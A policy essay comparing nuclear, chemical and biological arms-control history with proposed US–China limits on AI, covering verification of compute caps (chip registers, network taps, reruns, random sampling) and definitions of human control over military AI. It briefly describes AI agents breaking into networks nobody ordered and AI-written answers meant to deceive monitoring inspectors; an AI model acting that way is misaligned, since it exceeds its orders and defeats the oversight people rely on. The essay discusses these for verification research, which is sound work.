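In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept the inspections. The plan failed within months, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

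The trade-off explains part of this failure, since inspectors would have opened a closed country to its main rival. The order of the steps was just as important, because Moscow would have had to stop its programme while Washington kept both its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. Any plan for the United States to win the AI race and then write the rules would put Beijing in a similar position.

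In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about inspections for a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

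The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 solved the verification problem for one class of weapon. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many moved on trucks, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either.

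In the second round the Americans proposed continuous access to a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors could not tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

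Political change mattered as well as technical ingenuity. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country can make arms control possible, because a rival that used to expect deception may take a calculated risk on a closely monitored deal.

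Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and in 2012 it emerged that Russia had tested missiles the treaty banned. Washington formally accused Russia in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The seven years between the discovery and the withdrawal support this complaint. But the violation came to light after inspections had ended, so it is poor evidence that inspections do not work.

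Both countries also worried that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. An AI agreement between the US and China could raise the same worry if a third country learned to train frontier models.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular data exchanges. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that in 2021 the Biden administration agreed to extend the treaty unconditionally for five years. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

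New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) blames the war in Ukraine and American fears that China's nuclear build-up meant the United States needed more weapons. Neither reason concerns the inspection method, which the United States and Russia had used for years. Verification makes a treaty possible but does not ensure that governments will want to renew or replace it.

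### Agreements that limited nothing

During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter line. They used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. The incident channel is meant for messages of this kind. Moscow read and answered Washington's messages in 1967, but Beijing has often failed to do the same on its lines with Washington.

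The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with harassment between American and Soviet warships and aircraft, which had sometimes led to collisions. It required them to keep clear of each other's formations, signal what they were doing and stop simulating attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to go over complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

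Neither agreement reduced anyone's forces, and both outlasted the Soviet Union. The naval rules did not need inspectors because captains could see for themselves whether the other side obeyed. Scharre and Lamberth suggest similar rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels. This is a promising use of the precedent because the rules would cover a ship's movements, so nobody would have to examine its software. Such rules would not help with AI whose effects are hidden, such as software that advises a commander.

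### Gas, germs and lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had already given up such weapons, but the Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme. It came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth in 1992.

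Scharre and Lamberth still count the ban among the more successful agreements because most countries obeyed it. That standard is reasonable for a worldwide ban, but in a deal between two rivals, each needs the other to comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, and its member states finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. The treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose, so the rules can cover new poisons without banning industrial chemistry. Inspectors can visit thousands of commercial plants under procedures that protect trade secrets.

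But the convention has not stopped every attack. Syria kept using gas after joining in 2013. Scharre and Lamberth explain that Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's ruler, was attacking his own people and did not fear that they would retaliate with gas. Most armies can do without gas because they have other ways to kill, and their opponents might use it too.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers succeeded because it is narrow. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows ones that dazzle them temporarily, which are nearly as useful on a battlefield. No army has fielded the banned kind, even though there are no inspections. The Lima statement resembles this ban because it also ruled out something that neither side wanted. Promises of this kind may hold well, but they are little evidence that the same governments would give up something they value.

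### Nuclear safeguards

People who want an international inspectorate for AI usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their civilian nuclear plants. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency compares what a government declares with what IAEA inspectors find and with information from other sources, such as satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, so a false declaration has to be consistent with all of this evidence to go undetected.

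The system relies mainly on bookkeeping. A plant reports how much uranium or plutonium it had at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. Inspectors compare the resulting total with what is physically there. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and uses that figure to judge how large a discrepancy matters.

Governments accept inspections of nuclear plants partly because the plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else. They resist inspections that would reveal more. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and enrichment plants but did not include monitoring of military bases. Coe and Vaynman attribute this omission to Iran's fear of revealing targets.

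Safeguards have failed more than once. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites have not settled the dispute over its programme, and the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended in 2026 without agreement. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

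Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. He rates a shared database of public information about AI development as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies gets a medium rating. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low one, since no institution has the power to demand it. In these ratings, which are one author's judgement, the tools that are easiest to introduce are also the easiest to evade.

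The system is also unequal. Its inspections mainly cover countries that gave up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, keep theirs. It is therefore a better model for how the two might supervise AI in other countries than for how they might inspect each other. The INF Treaty and New START are closer precedents for mutual inspection, but China has never joined a treaty of that kind. Its 2015 promise to the United States on cyber theft, discussed in a later section, did not limit any weapons.

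### How AI compares

The table applies the conditions from these cases to a cap on large training runs in data centres and to restrictions on AI in weapons.

| Condition | Case where it mattered | Cap on AI training in data centres | Restrictions on AI in weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating would gain a country little | Blinding lasers | Poor if a small lead could be decisive, otherwise fair | Poor: weapons that work without a radio link are valuable in war |
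| The rule is clear | INF Treaty | Good at first: an amount of computation | Poor: countries disagree about "human control" |
| Outsiders can see violations | Battleships | Fair: large sites are visible, but their work is not | Poor: a software change leaves no outward sign |
| Inspections reveal little else | Nuclear safeguards | Poor with today's methods | Poor: inspectors would learn how the weapon fights |
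| Few countries need to agree | New START | Good: two countries build nearly all frontier models | Poor: many armies and armed groups can use them |
| Cheating takes a long time to pay off | Battleships | Fair: a hidden site takes time to build and fill with chips | Poor: an update can take minutes |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach similar conclusions about checking compliance. They judge that countries could not verify rules for data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verification of AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after the same effort.

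Some military uses are better candidates for agreement than the second column suggests. Perry World House thinks agreements on nuclear uses of AI may have more potential than agreements on other uses of AI or on other nuclear subjects. Only a few countries have nuclear weapons, and all of them fear a launch by mistake. But outsiders cannot see what software runs inside a nuclear command centre, so these agreements would have to rest on common interest, as the ban on blinding lasers does.

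### Where the comparisons fail

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel for an AI agreement than nuclear arms control is, because it binds private firms through national law. Frontier models are built by private companies with customers and investors to satisfy, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own all of them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) compares a company head's power to release a model with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. However, a launch kills directly, while a release does harm only through what people later do with the model. Governments have also never offered nuclear weapons to the public.

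Nuclear safeguards also depend on keeping count of material, which does not work for software. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original untouched, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft. Most proposals for verification concentrate on chips because, unlike models, they can be counted. A limit on chips would still do little about models that already exist, especially open-weight ones.

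A third difference is the value of the civilian uses that a limit would sacrifice. The NPT could offer its members nuclear power while denying them bombs, because a power station does not need weapons-grade material. A cap on AI training would block any run above the limit, whether the model was meant to help develop better weapons or better medicines. A rule based on purpose, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would preserve civilian uses, but inspectors would have to establish what each model was for.

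The speed of change in AI is another difficulty. The INF Treaty took seven years to negotiate, during which the missiles changed little. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may have changed substantially before negotiators finish. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training limit that took seven years to agree would be about 2,000 times too high by the time it was signed. A treaty would need a quick way to revise its limits.

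Rules written for a new technology can also leave loopholes. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work best when they address what a weapon is intended to do and leave out technical details that may change. This advice is hard to follow for AI because intentions are much harder to inspect than chips.

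### The reply that nuclear control also looked hopeless

Supporters of AI limits can point out that nuclear arms control seemed impossible too. The Baruch Plan, the complete test ban, the 1964 freeze and the first round of INF talks all failed. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Yet the superpowers limited their missiles and later destroyed thousands of them. Twice, better verification turned a failed negotiation into a successful one, which is a good reason to invest in it before a treaty seems likely.

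But this took 26 years, from the Baruch Plan to SALT I, and by then the superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads. The world survived that period because neither side could use its weapons without being destroyed. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that AI may offer no such basis if the winner of the race gains a lasting monopoly. In that case, a treaty reached after 26 years would be useless. If AI progress levels off, or the main dangers are accidents and misuse, a slow and partial process like the nuclear one would still be worthwhile.

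The reply also omits the efforts that never succeeded. Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time, largely because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Countries spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspections. AI in weapons is more like these cases than like missiles. Training AI in data centres is more like the missiles of 1964, which the superpowers could not yet monitor well enough to limit but could by 1972.

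## Whether limits on AI in data centres can be verified

A government checking a limit on AI training today could use satellites to find many of a rival's large data centres, but it could not tell what the computers inside were doing. Engineers have proposed several ways to find out, some of which use equipment already on sale. Nobody appears to have shown that a complete system works against a government determined to cheat.

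### What each side would have to prove

If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would have to show where its AI chips are, what they are running, and that it is running nothing relevant anywhere else. The usual starting point, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), is a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors have to check all compute above it.

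Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each country would declare its large clusters of chips and what it used them for. The other side would then check four claims:

- The chips did the work that the country declared.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared chips did nothing else of any size.
- The country has no other large clusters.

A party that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, it would hide a cluster and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

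The claim that a country has no hidden clusters is the hardest to prove, because it requires showing that something doesn't exist. Harack and colleagues point out that the supply of chips is finite. This helps because any chip that inspectors have accounted for cannot be in secret use.

Low thresholds, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty, make small gaps in the count of chips more dangerous. Suppose a country has a million chips like Nvidia's H100 and inspectors find 98 per cent of them. On the treaty's figures, the missing 20,000 could reach the prohibited level of 10^24 operations in about 14 hours, if their owner could link them efficiently. With a threshold 100 times higher, they would need about two months.

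### Why the chips are only the start

Inspectors can verify a limit on missiles mostly by counting them, but counting chips is much less useful for verifying limits on AI. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and the data centre looks the same in each case.

An inspector would ideally see the model's parameters, code and data to be sure what a computation was. But these are the most valuable things an AI company owns, and some of the data belongs to its customers. This creates the transparency–security trade-off for AI. Most research on AI verification aims to find a method for checking computations that is equivalent to the INF Treaty's factory sensor.

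The locations of data centres are also sensitive, because an army that depends on one will not want a rival to know where it is. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so governments may be willing to disclose these locations too. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors are less likely to see it by accident. This costs little if it is done before a site is built, but far more afterwards.

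### Planning for a difficult case

Harack and colleagues wanted conclusions that would survive changes in technology and politics, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train one large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
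- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Inspectors cannot concentrate on the largest data centres if training a model across several small ones becomes efficient. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that cheats could combine sites with about 5,000 chips each.

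On these assumptions, Harack and colleagues judged how well countries could verify six kinds of agreement, first with the tools of 2025 and then after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | With the tools of 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
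| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most agreements that countries could already verify involve giving something or building something together. A limit on data centres, by contrast, requires each side to make believable claims about computations that the other cannot see.

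The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, is more optimistic. It lists the amount of compute, and how its owner divides it between training and other work, among the things that can be verified "today or in the near future". The two assessments probably differ because the brief assumes a company that wants to cooperate, whose records an auditor can check, while Harack and colleagues assume a government that will cheat if it can get away with it.

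### Looking from outside

Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. Together with trade records and intelligence, these images make it risky for a country to leave a large site out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues still treat satellite images as a supplement, because a government could build underground, disguise a site or spread its chips across many ordinary buildings.

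A site's electricity use shows roughly how many chips it could be running, but not what they are doing. Sensors close to the chips could reveal more, because chips draw power in different patterns for different kinds of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current supplied to Nvidia H200 chips during training, ordinary use of models and non-AI work. In some recordings, the operator hid training inside work declared as serving customers. These recordings make the test much more useful than one with only honest operators, but conditions in a laboratory are very different from those in a data centre run by a hostile state.

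Power readings can also help check whether a company has declared all the work its chips did. If the declared work needs only 70 per cent of the hours the chips were available, they should have been idle for the rest, and a meter can show whether they were. But the readings are imprecise, so a small amount of secret work could go undetected.

### Registers and inspectors

A chip register would work like the records for nuclear material. Factories would give each AI chip a unique identifier, and owners would report whenever they moved, sold or scrapped one. Inspectors would visit data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras to show whether anyone removed chips.

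Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". The main drawbacks of inspection are that it takes a lot of labour and that inspectors cannot watch a site all the time.

Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. A full Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled American chips, and Beijing might refuse to make one unless Washington promised not to punish the buyers. Huawei's chips would have to be in the register too, which would mean letting inspectors into China's chip factories.

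A register would probably also leave out the graphics chips in gaming computers, since including them would extend the treaty to computers in millions of homes. But the best of these chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Anyone trying to evade the treaty could gradually collect them.

### Security features in the chips

Features built into chips could help verify limits on AI. Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let them start only with approved software. Some AI chips also offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without either seeing the other's. With both features, a chip could sign a record of which model it ran and on what data, and a test program could examine a model without revealing it.

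Servers around the world could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. A chip can delay its reply to seem further away, but not closer. But the method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could protect their keys from a well-funded government.

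These features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip does, but they are the hardest to trust. China would have to believe that Nvidia had hidden nothing in its designs, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. Nobody can fully check the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Existing security features of this kind also have a poor record. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own features and those of its competitor AMD.

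Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. New hardware features therefore make more sense as a long-term project than as the basis for an agreement in the next few years.

### Separate monitoring devices

It may be easier to attach simpler devices around the AI chips than to change the chips themselves. These devices do not have to be fast, so engineers can design them for security and both governments can examine them. Harack and colleagues think some of these devices could be built and installed after as little as several months of focused work.

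One option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to and from customers, but is too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables, but would not need to see the code. Of all the proposals, this is the most like the INF sensor, because it enforces the rule without revealing what the chips are computing.

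Another option is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, builds a whole system around taps. It relies on "hashes", which are short codes computed from data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, but if anyone changes the data, the hash no longer matches. The system would work as follows:

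1. A tap watches the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It sends the other government hashes of everything that passes, and nothing else.
2. The operator keeps the original data. It also computes the hashes itself, to make sure that the tap is not sending out secrets.
3. Later, the other government picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre.
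4. At least three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by each government and one by a third party, run the same work again. They check that it gives the recorded result and that it was allowed.
5. If the computers agree, a very short answer leaves the room, and both governments see it.

An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the work or something may have broken, so the two governments have to investigate.

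Harack and colleagues would do the checking in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. (The section on the Gulf considers whether such a centre could be in a third country.) In Cankaya's system, each rival relies on its own computer and compares the answers, so they don't need a computer that both trust. The only parts both must trust are simple ones, such as the glass that splits a beam of light between two cables. Cankaya argues that this matters because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to make electronics that both rivals could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

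Any system of this kind must also stop results leaving by another route. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* sets out to measure how much information could still get out. If a permitted computation almost perfectly predicts a data centre's output, that output can carry little of the results of secret work. A cheat could still train a model inside the data centre, but would struggle to use it.

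Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the site, and taps on the much busier links inside about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $30 billion project such as Stargate UAE, that would be less than $3 million for the outside links and between $60 million and $450 million for the inside ones. Either is affordable, so cost is unlikely to prevent a treaty.

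### How much a random check can prove

Rerunning everything would need as many computers as the original work, but a small random sample can be enough. Suppose that a share f of the work breaks the rules, and inspectors check n pieces chosen at random. The chance that one piece is innocent is 1 − f, so the chance that all n are innocent is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

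1 − (1 − f)^n

| Pieces checked | Chance of detection if 1% of the work breaks the rules | Chance of detection if 0.1% does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so three hundred checks are as informative about a billion pieces of work as about a million.

But a small share of a large fleet can still be a lot of compute. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.1 per cent is 200 chips. On the figures in MIRI's draft, 200 H100s would reach the prohibited level in about two months. Inspectors making only 100 checks a day would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding the secret work on any one day, but a better than 99 per cent chance over the two months. They might find it only near the end, though, and slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

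The formula also depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the sample can include work from every chip. If a country does all its secret training on chips the inspectors don't know about, no number of random checks will find it. Random checks therefore cannot replace the register or the search for hidden sites.

Inspectors must also choose unpredictably, and the operator must hand over the hashes before learning which pieces they will pick. Otherwise the operator could prepare innocent-looking records for those pieces alone.

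The 95 per cent figure also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of catching a violation involving 1 per cent of the work. False alarms may be a bigger problem. If one check in 1,000 fails because of an innocent fault, about three in 3,000 would fail at a site that followed the rules. At a site where 0.1 per cent of the work broke the rules, about six would fail, three of them because of innocent faults. Inspectors could not tell from a single failure which kind of site they were looking at.

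Cankaya compares this danger to the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons, and wants both governments to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check. They would also need a long trial period to learn how often equipment fails when no one is cheating.

### Asking the people who work there

Training a frontier model has usually taken hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview these people regularly and privately, on agreed subjects. A treaty could also protect and reward anyone who reported a violation.

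The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that someone would speak up. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would fall to 18 per cent. Even that may be too high, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Secret projects will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

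Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology, so a treaty could use them from the first day. They also make the technical methods harder to defeat, because anyone who helps tamper with chips or monitors might reveal it. But whistleblowers would have to rely for protection on the government they were reporting. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to American inspectors would be taking an enormous risk, and an American who reported one to Chinese inspectors might be prosecuted for espionage.

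Baker and colleagues divide verification into six separate layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors combined with reruns, whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could cover all four claims by itself, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six. But the layers are less independent than this suggests, because a government that can keep a project secret from its engineers' friends and from foreign spies is probably also good at hiding chips.

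### Rules on training and rules on use

Limits on large training runs are easier to verify than limits on use. Large runs use thousands of chips for months and need fast connections between them, and a cap is a number that both sides can calculate. A rule on use may apply to every answer from every copy of a model. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. The computation then matches exactly what the operator declared, so someone has to judge what the answers were for.

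Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors in the sealed room could read a sample of the answers. The inspectors would have to resist answers written to deceive them, and researchers have not shown that they can. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so monitoring on that scale could miss a single dangerous cyberattack, which might need far less computing power.

A cap on training is easier to define than a limit on serving customers, but it can be more expensive to monitor by tapping network links. When a model serves customers, a few hundred chips can work as a separate group, and a cheap tap on the group's outside link captures every question and answer. During training, the relevant data flows between the chips, so inspectors have to tap the busy internal links or treat the whole cluster as one group.

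Some deployment norms would be much easier to verify than a training cap or a ban on certain uses. If the two countries promised to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, a developer could compare hashes to show that it had released the same model it tested. Nobody would have to search for hidden data centres, because the developer would be proving something it had done. The promise would not cover models that the developer kept for itself, and the tests would be only as reliable as the science behind them. MIRI's *Summary* observes that in 2026 the abilities of AI were still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them.

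Inspectors cannot track an open-weight model after its release, so rules on its use can be enforced only in the large data centres they already monitor. It would be far more practical for China's open-weight developers to promise testing before release than to promise control over how people use the models afterwards.

### What existed by late 2026

Most of the parts exist in some form, but at very different stages.

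| Method | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Inspections, cameras and interviews | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Confidential computing | On sale in some AI chips, but probably not secure against a determined state |
| Network taps | In commercial use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange, but not in a form that rival states could trust |
| Exact reruns of AI work | Demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters |
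| Power and current sensors | Laboratory recordings and tests |
| Proofs that reveal no data | Demonstrated on a model with 13 billion parameters |

Exact reruns are difficult because AI chips round numbers, so small differences in the order of addition change the result. Cankaya has shown that software can reproduce the rounding if the operator records details such as how many requests the chip handled together. The demonstration software is slow and used a model far smaller than frontier models.

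The proofs in the last row are "zero-knowledge proofs", which show mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents. They would remove the need for a sealed room. For the 13-billion-parameter model, one proof took a single chip about 13 minutes. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could make about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the work broke the rules. That calculation covers running a model, and each proof takes more computation for larger models.

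Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test a model in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. But this was the easiest kind of case, because a friendly government was testing a willing company. The United States and China do not appear to have tried any of these methods on each other.

Little money has gone into work on verification. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 130 H100 chips, for one promising type of monitoring device. They expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for similar devices.

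### What sceptics doubt

Dodge and Hochberg object that nobody can see from outside what a model is doing. This is a fair objection to satellite monitoring, but it does not apply to a tap that records every answer the model gives, or to a cable slow enough to make joint training impractical.

Hidden chips are a better reason for doubt, because a secret cluster could train a banned model even if every technical check on declared sites worked perfectly. Supporters reply that a cheat would have to get the chips past the register, power and cool them, and keep everyone involved quiet, and that a mistake in any of these could expose the project. This argument is convincing for a cluster of 100,000 chips, but much less so for one of 1,000.

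Hidden chips become a bigger problem every year as algorithms improve. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 hidden chips could do after three years what would take 27,000 today. Baker and colleagues accept that no treaty could hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to supervise the newest models while governments prepare defences against them. On that view, a verification system is worth having even if it becomes too easy to evade after five years. MIRI, however, wants to prevent superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, which might take longer than five years.

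Some doubt that a useful system has to be so elaborate. One reader's comment on *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that an early system needs only to give a warning. The reader would build it around simple measurements that distinguish types of work, though Baker and colleagues consider such measurements too coarse to rely on. This system could be ready sooner and would suit an agreement under which a suspicious reading led to questions or a visit, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions.

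Military data centres may be the hardest problem to solve by engineering. A treaty that exempted them would let each government move forbidden training there, but one that covered them would require generals to accept a rival's equipment next to their most secret computers. Harack and colleagues suggest research on a compromise: inspectors would check a data centre built into shipping containers, and the army would then move it to a secret location with the monitors still attached. Nobody seems to have tried this, and an army would need to be very confident that the monitors could not reveal the location.

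*How to Catch a GPU* focuses on the technology and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which governments cannot ignore. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate starts only when countries make a serious effort, and nothing the US or China has published commits either country to making one.

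## Whether limits on military AI can be defined and checked

A rule that a person must take part in military decisions is hard to check because inspectors can't count human involvement as they can count chips in a data centre. Neither government has explained what taking part would mean. Under the loosest of the three versions that Bessent gave after the Shenzhen summit, no "major military operation" may start without a human involved, which would still allow most of the military uses of AI that worry people.

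### Five hard cases

A missile defence system has to fire within seconds, so its crew switches it on and lets it choose which incoming missiles to hit. No navy would give this up, despite the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Such a system breaks only the strictest version of Bessent's limit, which covers every military decision. If switching the system on counts as a human taking part in the decision, it doesn't break that version either.

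A drone swarm raises the same question over a longer period. An officer launches it without knowing what it will find, and for the next hour the drones pick their own targets while jamming cuts them off from their base. The Red Cross has suggested limits, which Bessent did not mention, on how long such weapons may operate, where, and against what kinds of target. Those limits would make it easier for the officer to foresee the results of a launch.

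If AI drafts a list of targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds, the attack satisfies all three versions, even though the officer may not have made a real decision.

A cyberattack by an AI agent may satisfy none of them, or fall outside them altogether. A promise about launching operations does not cover an operation that no one meant to launch. An officer might order an agent to break into one network, and the agent might then enter ten more. In the break-ins of 2026, nobody had ordered an attack.

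In the last case, a leader has minutes to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons and relies on AI for advice. This complies with a rule that a human must decide, because the leader still makes the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. A president who receives a summary and a confidence score might not see that kind of detail.

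### What governments mean by human control

Specialists often distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop", who watches and can stop the weapon. Official wording is vaguer. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several versions. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states told the UN expert group in September 2025 that they wanted "meaningful human control". Each armed force can decide for itself what counts as "appropriate". The word "meaningful" seems to rule out an officer approving attacks without reading the information provided, but governments have not agreed on how to identify such cases.

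The current version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires only "appropriate" human judgement. It classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself, and is called operator-supervised if an operator can step in to stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories, and says they may be too coarse for new kinds of platform and target.

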